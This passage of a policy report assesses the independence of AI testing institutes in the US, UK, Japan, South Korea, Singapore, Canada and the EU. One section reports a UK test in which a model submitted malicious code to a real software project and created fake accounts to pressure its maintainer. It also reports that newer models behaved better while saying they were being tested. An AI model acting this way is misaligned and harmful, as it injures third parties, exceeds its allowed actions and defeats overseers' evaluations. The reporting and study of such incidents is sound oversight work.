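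The state-operator problem is growing. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs security agencies to make the most advanced AI models widely available to their staff. Mitchell notes that the NSA was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. Under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director decides which models need special attention, so the same agency uses advanced models and classifies them. The IAEA's requirements would not forbid this because they exclude military activities. A treaty partner worried about cyberattacks would probably want the certifier to look at the NSA first.

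The centre already works closely with national security agencies through a taskforce it leads on AI and national security, which NIST (2024) expected to expand across the federal government. The taskforce gives the centre access to weapons experts whom a civilian laboratory could not easily hire. As a result, however, some of the people who help design the tests work for departments that want to use the models.

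### A law, a new home or outside assessors

One remedy is to write the centre's existing functions into statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Supporters wanted more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. The law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, and might make job applicants less nervous about joining. On Transformer's account of the bill, however, the centre would still need developers' consent to see their models and would still fail the legal authority test.

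The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private organisations to audit AI models, and the largest developers would have to use a licensed auditor. Developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations, so even this bill would not let anyone require corrections. It has poor prospects in the current Congress because most Democrats oppose a provision that would override state AI laws, but its sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately.

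Other proposals would change who runs the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving it from NIST to another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department. The commerce secretary would still have authority over it in either case, so some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

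The Energy Department has supercomputers and weapons experts, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and has drawn criticism for its influence over the NRC. The Department of War would be a poor choice under the state-operator test because it is a major user of AI. The State Department has less interest in selling AI and has experience dealing with treaty partners. But its diplomats would be defending the country's record under the ban, so the centre would still need protection from the Secretary of State. An agency outside all these departments would avoid the worst conflicts of interest, but the Brennan Center points out that only Congress could establish and fund an independent one.

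The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, would leave the final decision with the government but bring in outside assessors. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, so that nobody outside could catch a mistake.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models. These centres already have secure facilities and work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive early access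 to models.

This would make assessments more independent of industry and put a second group of experts between the developer and the government's decision. It would do much less for independence from the state, because the Defense Department would choose and pay the assessors while wanting to use the same models. The proposal would suit a compliance certifier better if Congress chose the assessors and gave them the right to publish their conclusions.

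### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves possible

Because of the Supreme Court's ruling on removal, Congress may have to choose between giving the centre strong legal powers and protecting its director from dismissal. If Congress let the centre license auditors or block the release of models, the courts would very probably decide that it exercised executive power, and the president could then dismiss its director at will. The possible exception for bodies without executive power might cover a centre that only tested models, advised the government and published its findings.

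Dividing the work could avoid part of the problem. An office under the president would license releases and require developers to hand over their models. It would pass each model to a separate testing institute with a protected director. The institute would publish its verdict but have no power over the developer. The president could still approve a dangerous model, but the testers' objection would be public.

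A formal certificate addressed to foreign governments would be harder to protect, because the president normally speaks for the United States abroad. The institute could instead publish its findings and let the State Department issue the certificate. Treaty partners could then compare the two documents and ask about any differences.

Congress can also protect the centre's work without protecting its director's job. A law could require the centre to publish each verdict by a deadline, except for details that would help an attacker. Such a law would not have kept Burns in the post, but it would probably have barred a general order to stop publishing, like the one reported in June.

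## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than the American centre and publishes findings that embarrass developers, but no law protects it either. It depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as its own, because most of the models it tests belong to American companies. In September 2026, the White House asked those companies to withhold their newest models from British testers.

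### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A minister told the House of Commons that the new name better reflected the staff's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. A ban on weapons uplift would cover the same dangers, so the institute already does much of the technical work of a certifier.

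In law, the institute is only a directorate, or division, of a government department. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. He also abolished the science department and split its duties among three others, according to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Burnham could move the institute by announcement because no law had created it or assigned it to a department. Months later, the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the abolished department.

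The science department promoted AI as a source of growth, and its ministers also linked the institute to growth. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan said that the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

Taking the institute out of that department did not separate it from the promotion of AI. Responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through public services moved to the Cabinet Office at the same time, according to the government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. A new AI Taskforce, which reports to the prime minister, is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. Narayan is now minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so one politician is responsible for both testing AI and expanding its use. Japan's METI minister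 had a similar double role, although Narayan does not sign licences.

The move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister. This makes it easier for the directors to deliver a warning, but a certifier in the same position would have the conflict of interest that the White House's influence creates for the American centre.

### Seventeen days without new models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a developer to share a model, and that only legislation could change that. A developer that refuses faces no penalty. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was already worried in 2024 by press reports that the institute could not test some models before release, even though developers had promised at Sunak's 2023 AI summit to allow such testing.

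On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model as a result. Narayan lobbied Washington, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

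In the government's statement to parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models, but did not mention that the institute had lost access. He listed talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland, and confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

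A gap of 17 days could cover the whole period between a model's completion and its launch, leaving a certifier with nothing to test before release. The way the gap ended is also a concern, because if the institute has access to American models through a minister's negotiations, that minister has a reason to discourage findings that might annoy Washington. There is no public evidence that Narayan has done so. The seven tests were written for pressure from a regulator's own government and industry, but the institute also has to withstand pressure from a foreign government.

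A British law would solve only part of the problem. Most of the strongest models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch late there or not at all. The US government could also still forbid the developer to hand over an unreleased model.

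The difficulty would be smaller for a compliance certifier, which would mainly certify developers in the UK. The most important of these is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. The treaty would need to settle which country certifies a model that British and American staff built together.

### A law promised and not delivered

An earlier government agreed that Britain needed legislation on AI and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *getting the uks legislative strategy for ai right* says press reports at the time suggested that a bill would make developers' voluntary promises binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Ministers fund such a body but do not run it from day to day. The government said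 the aim was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration" with developers, so even this law might not have given the institute a right to see their models.

Ministers then became less definite. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began her answer by saying that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. When a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions in October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research.

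By early December 2026 the institute still had no statute. The closest legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. Narayan was considering changes to the bill on reporting AI incidents and near misses, but he did not propose a power to demand models.

Parliamentary committees want stronger oversight of AI. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator able to enforce its decisions. Two months later the business committee identified ten gaps in British oversight of AI, including no power to demand access to a model, to have its developer's safety claims independently checked, or to stop its release. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

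On 30 November Burnham told senior members of parliament that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. This was one of four principles for international talks Britain will lead in 2027 as president of the G20 group of large economies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He did not announce a bill.

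### Staff, partners and second jobs

In October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. Transformer estimated in July that the institute's staff was more than three times the size of the American centre's. Published comparisons of the two budgets imply that the institute spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It recruits good researchers although it pays less than AI companies, which suggests that some of them value the work for its own sake. Those researchers could leave quickly if ministers began to interfere with the work.

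Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The prime minister therefore heard about test results from someone who understood them. But as adviser she also helped to attract investment from the industry whose models the institute tested. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) mentions her support for work on economic growth, and Narayan thanked her for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies to build data centres.

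Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She is now the institute's vice-chair and an adviser on security to the AI Taskforce, and the government plans to appoint someone else to advise the prime minister. The new arrangement is better if the next adviser has no post at the institute, because someone outside the institute will then do the promotional work.

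Like many experts in the field, Leung used to work for a developer, OpenAI. So did Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, who has since co-founded an organisation called Resolution. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. That experience is useful for testing models' hacking ability, but it can also raise questions because GCHQ is a likely user of the strongest models.

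Developers have also hired people from the prime minister's office. Lord Booth-Smith, who was Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded the institute, heads Anthropic's policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former adviser on AI to the prime minister. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. The committee chair Chi Onwurah called holding both posts "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it.

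Clifford does not work for the institute, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should develop a research programme with ARIA on verifying AI systems. If it did so while Clifford chaired ARIA, one of Anthropic's lobbyists would head a public body working with the institute, which tests Anthropic's models.

In 2025 the government signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services, and the one with OpenAI also covered investment in data centres. The institute itself has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, the developer it would most need to judge if it were a certifier. Joint research can teach testers things about a model that they would not learn from outside, but it also gives them colleagues at the company and a reason to keep the partnership going.

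Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also give the institute the duty of promoting British companies that evaluate AI models and helping them win business, because the government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Promoting inspectors is less harmful than promoting the technology they inspect, but the inspectors' customers would include AI developers. An institute that wanted British firms to win contracts might hesitate to report a problem that a British evaluator had missed.

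### Unwelcome findings

The best evidence that the institute is independent of developers is the number of faults it finds. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. However, developers usually want to know about such faults before launch. A public dispute in which the institute advised against a release the developer wanted would be stronger evidence, but there is no well-known example.

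On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI might improve too quickly for people to keep it under control, though they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham read the passage to members of parliament the next day. His office published the letter that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and the institute posted it too.

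The letter shows that the directors can reach the prime minister directly, but not that they could deliver a message he disliked. Burnham may well have asked for the warning, since he had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, and it arrived the day before he presented his four principles.

Members of parliament have found the institute harder to reach. Liam Byrne complained to de Zoete in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that the institute had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away. According to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), de Zoete gave evidence on 13 October alongside the most senior official in the Cabinet Office. An official who testifies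 next to the head of the department may find it difficult to criticise that department.

### The tester investigates its own test

In July 2026 the institute itself caused an incident. In a cyber test with internet access and without the usual safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

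According to Narayan's statement to parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the institute stopped all relevant work when it detected the incident, then investigated and published the results. It then began to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run and isolate models more securely. Narayan also discussed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of them, including the institute's. He did not mention any outside investigator.

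In October the institute published a second study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. The model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

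These publications count in the institute's favour. It disclosed an embarrassing failure, and the second study reported bad news about a developer whose goodwill the institute depends on. But both organisations that examined the incident had a stake in the conclusion. The institute would look better if the model was mainly to blame, and Anthropic if the test was badly designed. Neither seems to have chosen the conclusion that suited it, but outsiders have to trust both about what the complete logs contain.

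The National Cyber Security Centre advised the institute on its new precautions. The centre has the expertise to review a failed test, but it is part of GCHQ and regularly works with the institute. Foreign governments would probably want a reviewer from outside the British state. They could require a certifier to give its logs to another country's institute whenever one of the certifier's tests affected a third party. The institute is also helping the British government draw up plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents. Those plans should cover who takes charge if the institute caused the incident.

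### The institute on the seven tests

| Test | On paper | In practice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Fail | Fail | No statute gives the institute any powers, and developers withheld new models in 2026 without consequences |
| Separation | Fail | Partial | The minister for AI promotes the technology and oversees the institute, whose technical head also did promotional work |
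| Outside pressure | Fail | Partial | No law protects its directors or its right to publish, but it has disclosed unwelcome findings |
| Resources | Partial | Pass | Ministers can change its budget, but its own staff can find faults that developers have missed |
| Staff interest | Partial | No separate grade | Civil service rules cover employees, but the institute also does research with companies it tests |
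| Reporting | Fail | Partial | It has no legal right to report independently, but its directors wrote to the prime minister |
| State operator | Partial | No separate grade | The Cabinet Office contains the institute and leads the civil service's adoption of AI |

The institute gets a failing grade for legal authority in practice, while the American centre got a partial, even though the institute has probably learned more about the leading models. The grade depends on what happens when someone refuses to cooperate, and in September the institute could only wait while a minister negotiated.

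Civil service rules give the two directors some protection by requiring appointment on merit and forbidding arbitrary dismissal. The Cabinet Office could still tell them not to publish, or move them to other work after an awkward finding. The institute has kept publishing under three prime ministers, but nobody outside government knows whether any of them asked it to stop.

The state-operator problem grew when the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Staff there have used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan has announced an urgent extension of the programme. If the institute found that a model in the programme was unsafe, it would be criticising its own department's project. The institute also works with the defence ministry's laboratory, which does not affect the grade, but treaty partners might ask whether the institute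 could examine the armed forces' models.

### What the nuclear regulator's legal form would change

Britain has a safety regulator with most of the protections the institute lacks. The Energy Act 2013 made the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a public corporation with its own board, and ONR took over nuclear regulation in April 2014. It licenses nuclear sites, and its inspectors can enter them and demand information. Ministers can give ONR general directions but normally cannot tell it how to use its regulatory powers in a particular case. The industry pays for most of ONR's work through charges.

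When foreign reviewers visited in January 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions was ONR's sponsor, overseeing its board and finances, while the energy department was responsible for promoting nuclear power. Work and Pensions, which mainly pays pensions and benefits, is an unusual sponsor for a nuclear regulator, but it gains nothing from a new reactor.

In the summary of findings in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024), the reviewers raise no concern about ONR's independence. They praise its policy on openness and an independent assessment of its culture. Their main worry was that some British authorities had too few staff. The summary is weaker evidence for ONR than it appears, because the team was following up the 2019 findings at 15 organisations rather than examining ONR afresh. The IAEA also warns readers not to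 judge a country by its number of findings.

To give the institute the same form, parliament would have to create it by statute as a separate body with its own board. The law would need to let the institute demand models, test logs and details of safeguards, and either require corrections or refer the matter to an authority that could. The law would also have to bar ministers from directing a particular finding. Fees from developers could pay for the work, provided the law fixed them in a way that a dissatisfied company could not reverse.

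Developers might become less open with the institute if it gained statutory powers. They have shared details of their defences with it, perhaps partly because it cannot punish them. The business committee, which wants statutory powers, says voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible. Parliament could keep research and enforcement apart by giving the powers to a new AI regulator and making the institute its technical support organisation. Developers would still know that the regulator might act on what the institute learned, but the institute's researchers would not have to enforce the rules themselves.

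Finding a sponsor department without a stake in the technology would be harder than it was for ONR, because few departments run or sell reactors but almost all are adopting AI. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, offers a British alternative to departmental sponsorship. It answers to parliament, and its head serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only if both houses ask the monarch to do so. An institute with the same protection could refuse a certificate without the risk that the prime minister would dismiss its director.

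## Testing institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and the European Union

Outside Britain and the United States, governments have placed their AI testing institutes in different kinds of organizations. Japan's belongs to an agency that promotes information technology, South Korea's to a state research institute, Singapore's to a university and Canada's to the industry ministry. The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the five that can itself demand a developer's documents and have the developer fined for refusing. It is also responsible for helping European AI grow.

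### Japan: METI above a safety tester again

Japan's government launched its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). IPA has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency. METI supervises IPA, jointly with the Digital Agency since April 2025. METI also housed NISA, the nuclear regulator that failed before the Fukushima accident, so it is again overseeing a body that checks the safety of a technology the ministry promotes.

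METI has less control over the institute than it had over NISA. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research organisations. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a committee chaired by the institute's director assesses its projects, according to slides J-AISI (2026) published in July. The institute also issues no licences, and developers can release models without its approval, so METI has no decision to influence like the reactor licences its minister used to sign. It would have one if the institute became a compliance certifier.

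The number of ministries involved in J-AISI is a weak safeguard because they include the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency, both likely users of advanced AI, and several ministries responsible for industries that hope to adopt it. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A director with an unwelcome finding might have to satisfy more ministries than NISA did.

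METI's promotion of AI has grown alongside the institute. In the month the institute opened, METI began GENIAC, a programme that helps companies obtain the computing power to build AI models, according to a presentation by Tsuruoka (2025), a METI official. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi instructed METI's minister to help expand the institute to about 200 people and, on the same occasion, to develop a Japanese general-purpose AI model, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute (2026).

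The government has since committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years to a domestic model from a consortium led by SoftBank, as Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*. The first year's ¥387.3 billion is 44 times the ¥8.8 billion that a supplementary budget provided to strengthen the institute. If testers found that the new model made it easier to develop weapons, they would be reporting a fault in a project that the prime minister had assigned to one of their own supervisors.

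Since August 2025, IPA's work has also included investing in semiconductor and AI businesses and guaranteeing their debts, according to a May 2026 presentation by an IPA executive. IPA, which hosts the testers, could therefore own part of a company whose products they assess. NISA had many conflicts of interest, but it never invested in TEPCO.

### The institute's promotional purpose

Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Two of its three missions are to help spread trustworthy AI products and to strengthen Japanese competitiveness through international standards. The third, the only one that resembles the work of a safety regulator, is to deter uses of AI that threaten lives, property or national security.

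In March 2026 an official from the same office spoke to the institute's business working group about what the government expected of the institute. The slides began with Japan's low use of AI. In 2024 only 27% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States (Saito, 2026).

Safety testing can promote adoption, because companies are more willing to buy a product that somebody competent has checked. Safety and adoption conflict when a test result would delay a product or frighten its customers. The plan does not specify which aim should then come first, whereas even the law that governed NISA required METI's minister to put safety first.

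The government also links the institute to foreign investment. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive visited Takaichi, and on the same day the company signed a memorandum with the institute on sharing evaluation methods and developing tests. With the institute's director present, Takaichi thanked Anthropic for cooperating on safety and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. The meeting was not improper, but it gave the institute a reason to avoid a public dispute with a company whose investment the prime minister wanted.

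The Cabinet Office wants to consider becoming a joint supervisor of the institute, which would require a change in the law, and sharing the cost with METI. Both ideas came from an emergency proposal by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (2025). The Cabinet Office's plan cites stable funding and better coordination as reasons, and doesn't mention NISA or METI's conflict of interest. Joint supervision would weaken METI's control over the institute but wouldn't separate the institute from the promotion of AI, because the Cabinet Office runs Japan's AI strategy.

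### A promotional law and a bill with penalties

Japan's AI law, enacted in May 2025, is mainly meant to promote the use of AI. Article 16 tells the government to gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and offer guidance or advice. The law has no penalties, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) notes in an article on the first draft of a reform. The government has little power to compel companies, and some have already refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16, according to a government working group, which did not name them.

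On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen Japan's AI law, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The working group's version of 18 November would require providers of the most capable AI services to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information and order corrections. Only companies that ignored such a demand or order would face penalties, so a company could not be penalised for poor safety measures alone. The rules would cover AI that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and would apply to foreign companies whose services have enough users in Japan.

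A ban on weapons uplift would cover nearly the same dangers. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's article on the later outline (2026) reports that the bill would also expand the institute's role, but that the working group had not decided how far. The institute now fails on legal authority, but it would earn a partial grade if the government could force a developer to hand over a model and then pass it to the institute for testing.

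Companies disagreed about the reform when the working group consulted them. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary measures were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duties before a service launches. A compliance certifier would need such duties, because it would have to judge a model before customers could use it.

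Japan initially considered giving its institute a role closer to certification, which included accrediting AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. In 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party proposed that developers around the world should commission the institute to test their models before release. A developer that commissions a test can choose another tester if it expects a harsh result. Reactor owners in many countries also pay for their own regulation, but they can't choose a different regulator.

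Meanwhile, the government's ambitions for the industry are rising. Two days before the panel outlined the bill, news emerged that Japan would declare in its main national security documents that it aims to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China (*Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, 2026).

### Thirty staff and a part-time director

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office found that J-AISI could neither build its own evaluation tools nor evaluate models itself, because it lacked people and money. The institute had 31 staff, some shared with IPA and the research institute RIKEN. Its main products were guides for companies, and it relied on contractors such as the electronics company NEC for testing software. It did not check models for hidden back doors or deliberate malfunctions.

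J-AISI has published useful work within these limits. Its guides explain what a company should look for when it evaluates an AI system and how to attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool with its source code. The guides and the tool help companies examine their own products, which is different from examining a product that a company would prefer to keep private.

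The plan calls for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. By then the institute is supposed to run its own evaluations, including tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. The roadmap lists these weapons on the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement, which suggests that the planners had not yet decided how much priority to give them.

Some of the new staff will be on loan from ministries, which the Cabinet Office asked to send 13 officials for one or two years, three of them for security work. Japan's nuclear regulator has a no-return rule that stops its staff from moving back to METI, but the plan has no such rule for the institute. The institute's managers already have ties to the ministries. Hiramoto, a deputy executive director, previously worked for METI and the Digital Agency.

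The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive vice president and the chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group. This is a milder conflict of interest than a job with a developer would be, because insurers do not build the most advanced models. But large insurers buy a lot of AI, and it would be hard to justify a compliance certifier whose head also worked for a customer of the companies it judged. The AI law also does not give her a fixed term or protect her from dismissal.

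### South Korea: a state research institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor at Seoul Women's University and so came from outside both the industry and the ministry. ETRI offers engineers and equipment that a small new agency would struggle to obtain. But it also develops AI models and transfers technology to companies, so the testers work for the same organization as people who build what they test.

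The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees ETRI, promotes the Korean AI industry and enforces the country's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. The law provides for a safety institute but gives the strongest powers to the minister, who can demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to correct a violation. The institute can supply the technical evidence, but the minister decides what to do with it and is also responsible for the industry's growth. NISA had much the same relationship with METI's minister.

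The maximum fine under the law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so a large developer might find it cheaper to pay than to delay a launch. The government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year.

Members of parliament have already tried to strengthen the law, submitting nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026, according to Ahn (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24. One bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the law contains only general rules and has no separate system for such models.

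The institute deals directly with at least one foreign counterpart, J-AISI. In October 2026 they held their first joint technical workshop, where about 30 people from the two countries discussed model evaluation over two days. The Korean side presented its methods for attacking models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text, according to Akinai (2026), of Nihon Jiji Shimbun. This routine cooperation does not show whether the institute could tell Japan about a dangerous Korean model against the ministry's wishes.

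### Singapore: a university centre

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million from two public agencies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Lam Kwok Yan, a professor at the university, headed it.

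The university employs the researchers, which puts them further from ministers than testers in a government department are. They can publish in scientific journals, and an official who disliked a paper would have to put pressure on the university to stop it. Funding is the main route for influence, because a sponsor can decline to renew a grant without having to censor a finding. One of the centre's founding sponsors, IMDA, both regulates and develops Singapore's digital industry, a double role that paragraph 2.9 of the IAEA's requirements forbids for nuclear regulators.

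The institute cannot compel a developer to do anything, and Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance instead of a general AI law. The institute is best known for joint tests with other countries' institutes. In 2025 it published an exercise in which testers from several countries checked how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Anyone could download the models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, so the testers didn't need permission. A certifier would also have to test models that exist only on their developers' servers.

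### Canada: an industry ministry with a research programme

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry ministry, which also chooses who runs it. The government promised the institute C$50 million over five years and, in the same budget package, announced C$2 billion for computing power to help Canadian researchers and companies build AI. The institute's five-year promise is more secure than the yearly budgets that most public regulators receive.

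The Canadian institute's research goes through two bodies. CIFAR, a research charity, selects and funds projects by university scientists, while the National Research Council, a state laboratory, carries out work that the government requests. Scientists funded through CIFAR publish under their own names without a minister's approval, which protects their findings better than anything in the American or British arrangements. However, they mostly choose questions of scientific interest, whereas a certifier needs someone to test every new model by a deadline, even if the model is of little scientific interest.

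In July 2025, the Canadian and British institutes also announced the Alignment Project, a fund worth about ¥3 billion, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. It pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control and in line with human values. The research may one day help a certifier, but it does not assess particular companies.

Canada's institute has no power to demand a model for testing. A bill that would have regulated the most consequential AI systems lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that May, soon said that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. A tester in the industry ministry who refused to certify a system would have to tell colleagues who shared Solomon's view.

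### The European Union: powers and promotion in one office

The Commission is the European Union's executive, and its AI Office belongs to the department for communications networks, content and technology. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to source code from a developer, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

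A company that breaks the rules or refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that would be many thousands of times the Korean maximum. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The AI Office does not license models, so a developer can launch one first and the Commission then has to act if something is wrong. But the office does receive evidence about weapons uplift. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the law, lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks they should assess. Developers that sign it send the office a report on each such model. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the law.

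The office also promotes AI by helping to fund research, supporting start-ups and encouraging companies and public services to adopt it. J-AISI points out in its annual report that one team at the Commission handles both the legislation and the promotion of AI use. The office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, previously ran the department's work on AI and digital industry.

The EU's AI Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes AI. As with the American centre, Article 8(2) of the nuclear convention might permit this if the two functions were separate, but paragraph 2.9 of the IAEA's requirements would not. In practice, the officials responsible for each function report to the same managers. The EU is stricter with its members than with itself, in AI as in nuclear safety. The AI Act requires national AI authorities to work independently and impartially, but it has no comparable rule for the AI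 Office.

The Commission also proposes changes to the rules it enforces. In April 2025 it adopted a plan to make Europe a world leader in AI, and in November it announced a 16-month delay to the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI for choosing job applicants. The delay did not remove the duties on general-purpose models. Still, officials who want to enforce a rule strictly know that the Commission may soon propose to soften it.

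Some features of the office partly compensate. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of developers and can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, so it has to give reasons for them. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so French ministers could lobby for Mistral, the leading French developer, but could not order the office to clear its model. None of the four national institutes has that protection from its own government when it tests a domestic developer's model.

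### What each home buys and costs

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts AI testers into three types. In Britain and the United States, the government builds its own ability to evaluate models. The EU relies on law and market rules, while Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source software and researchers. Japan says it wants to combine the best of all three. The classification helps compare testers' skills but doesn't cover who can overrule the testers, which matters more for a certifier.

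Of these hosts, a university gives a testing institute the most freedom to speak, but nobody has to answer the institute's questions, and it has no obvious way to tell a prime minister that a launch must stop. A state laboratory such as ETRI has more equipment and closer ties to government. However, it may be competing with the companies it tests or selling them technology, so developers could reasonably hesitate to show it their unreleased models.

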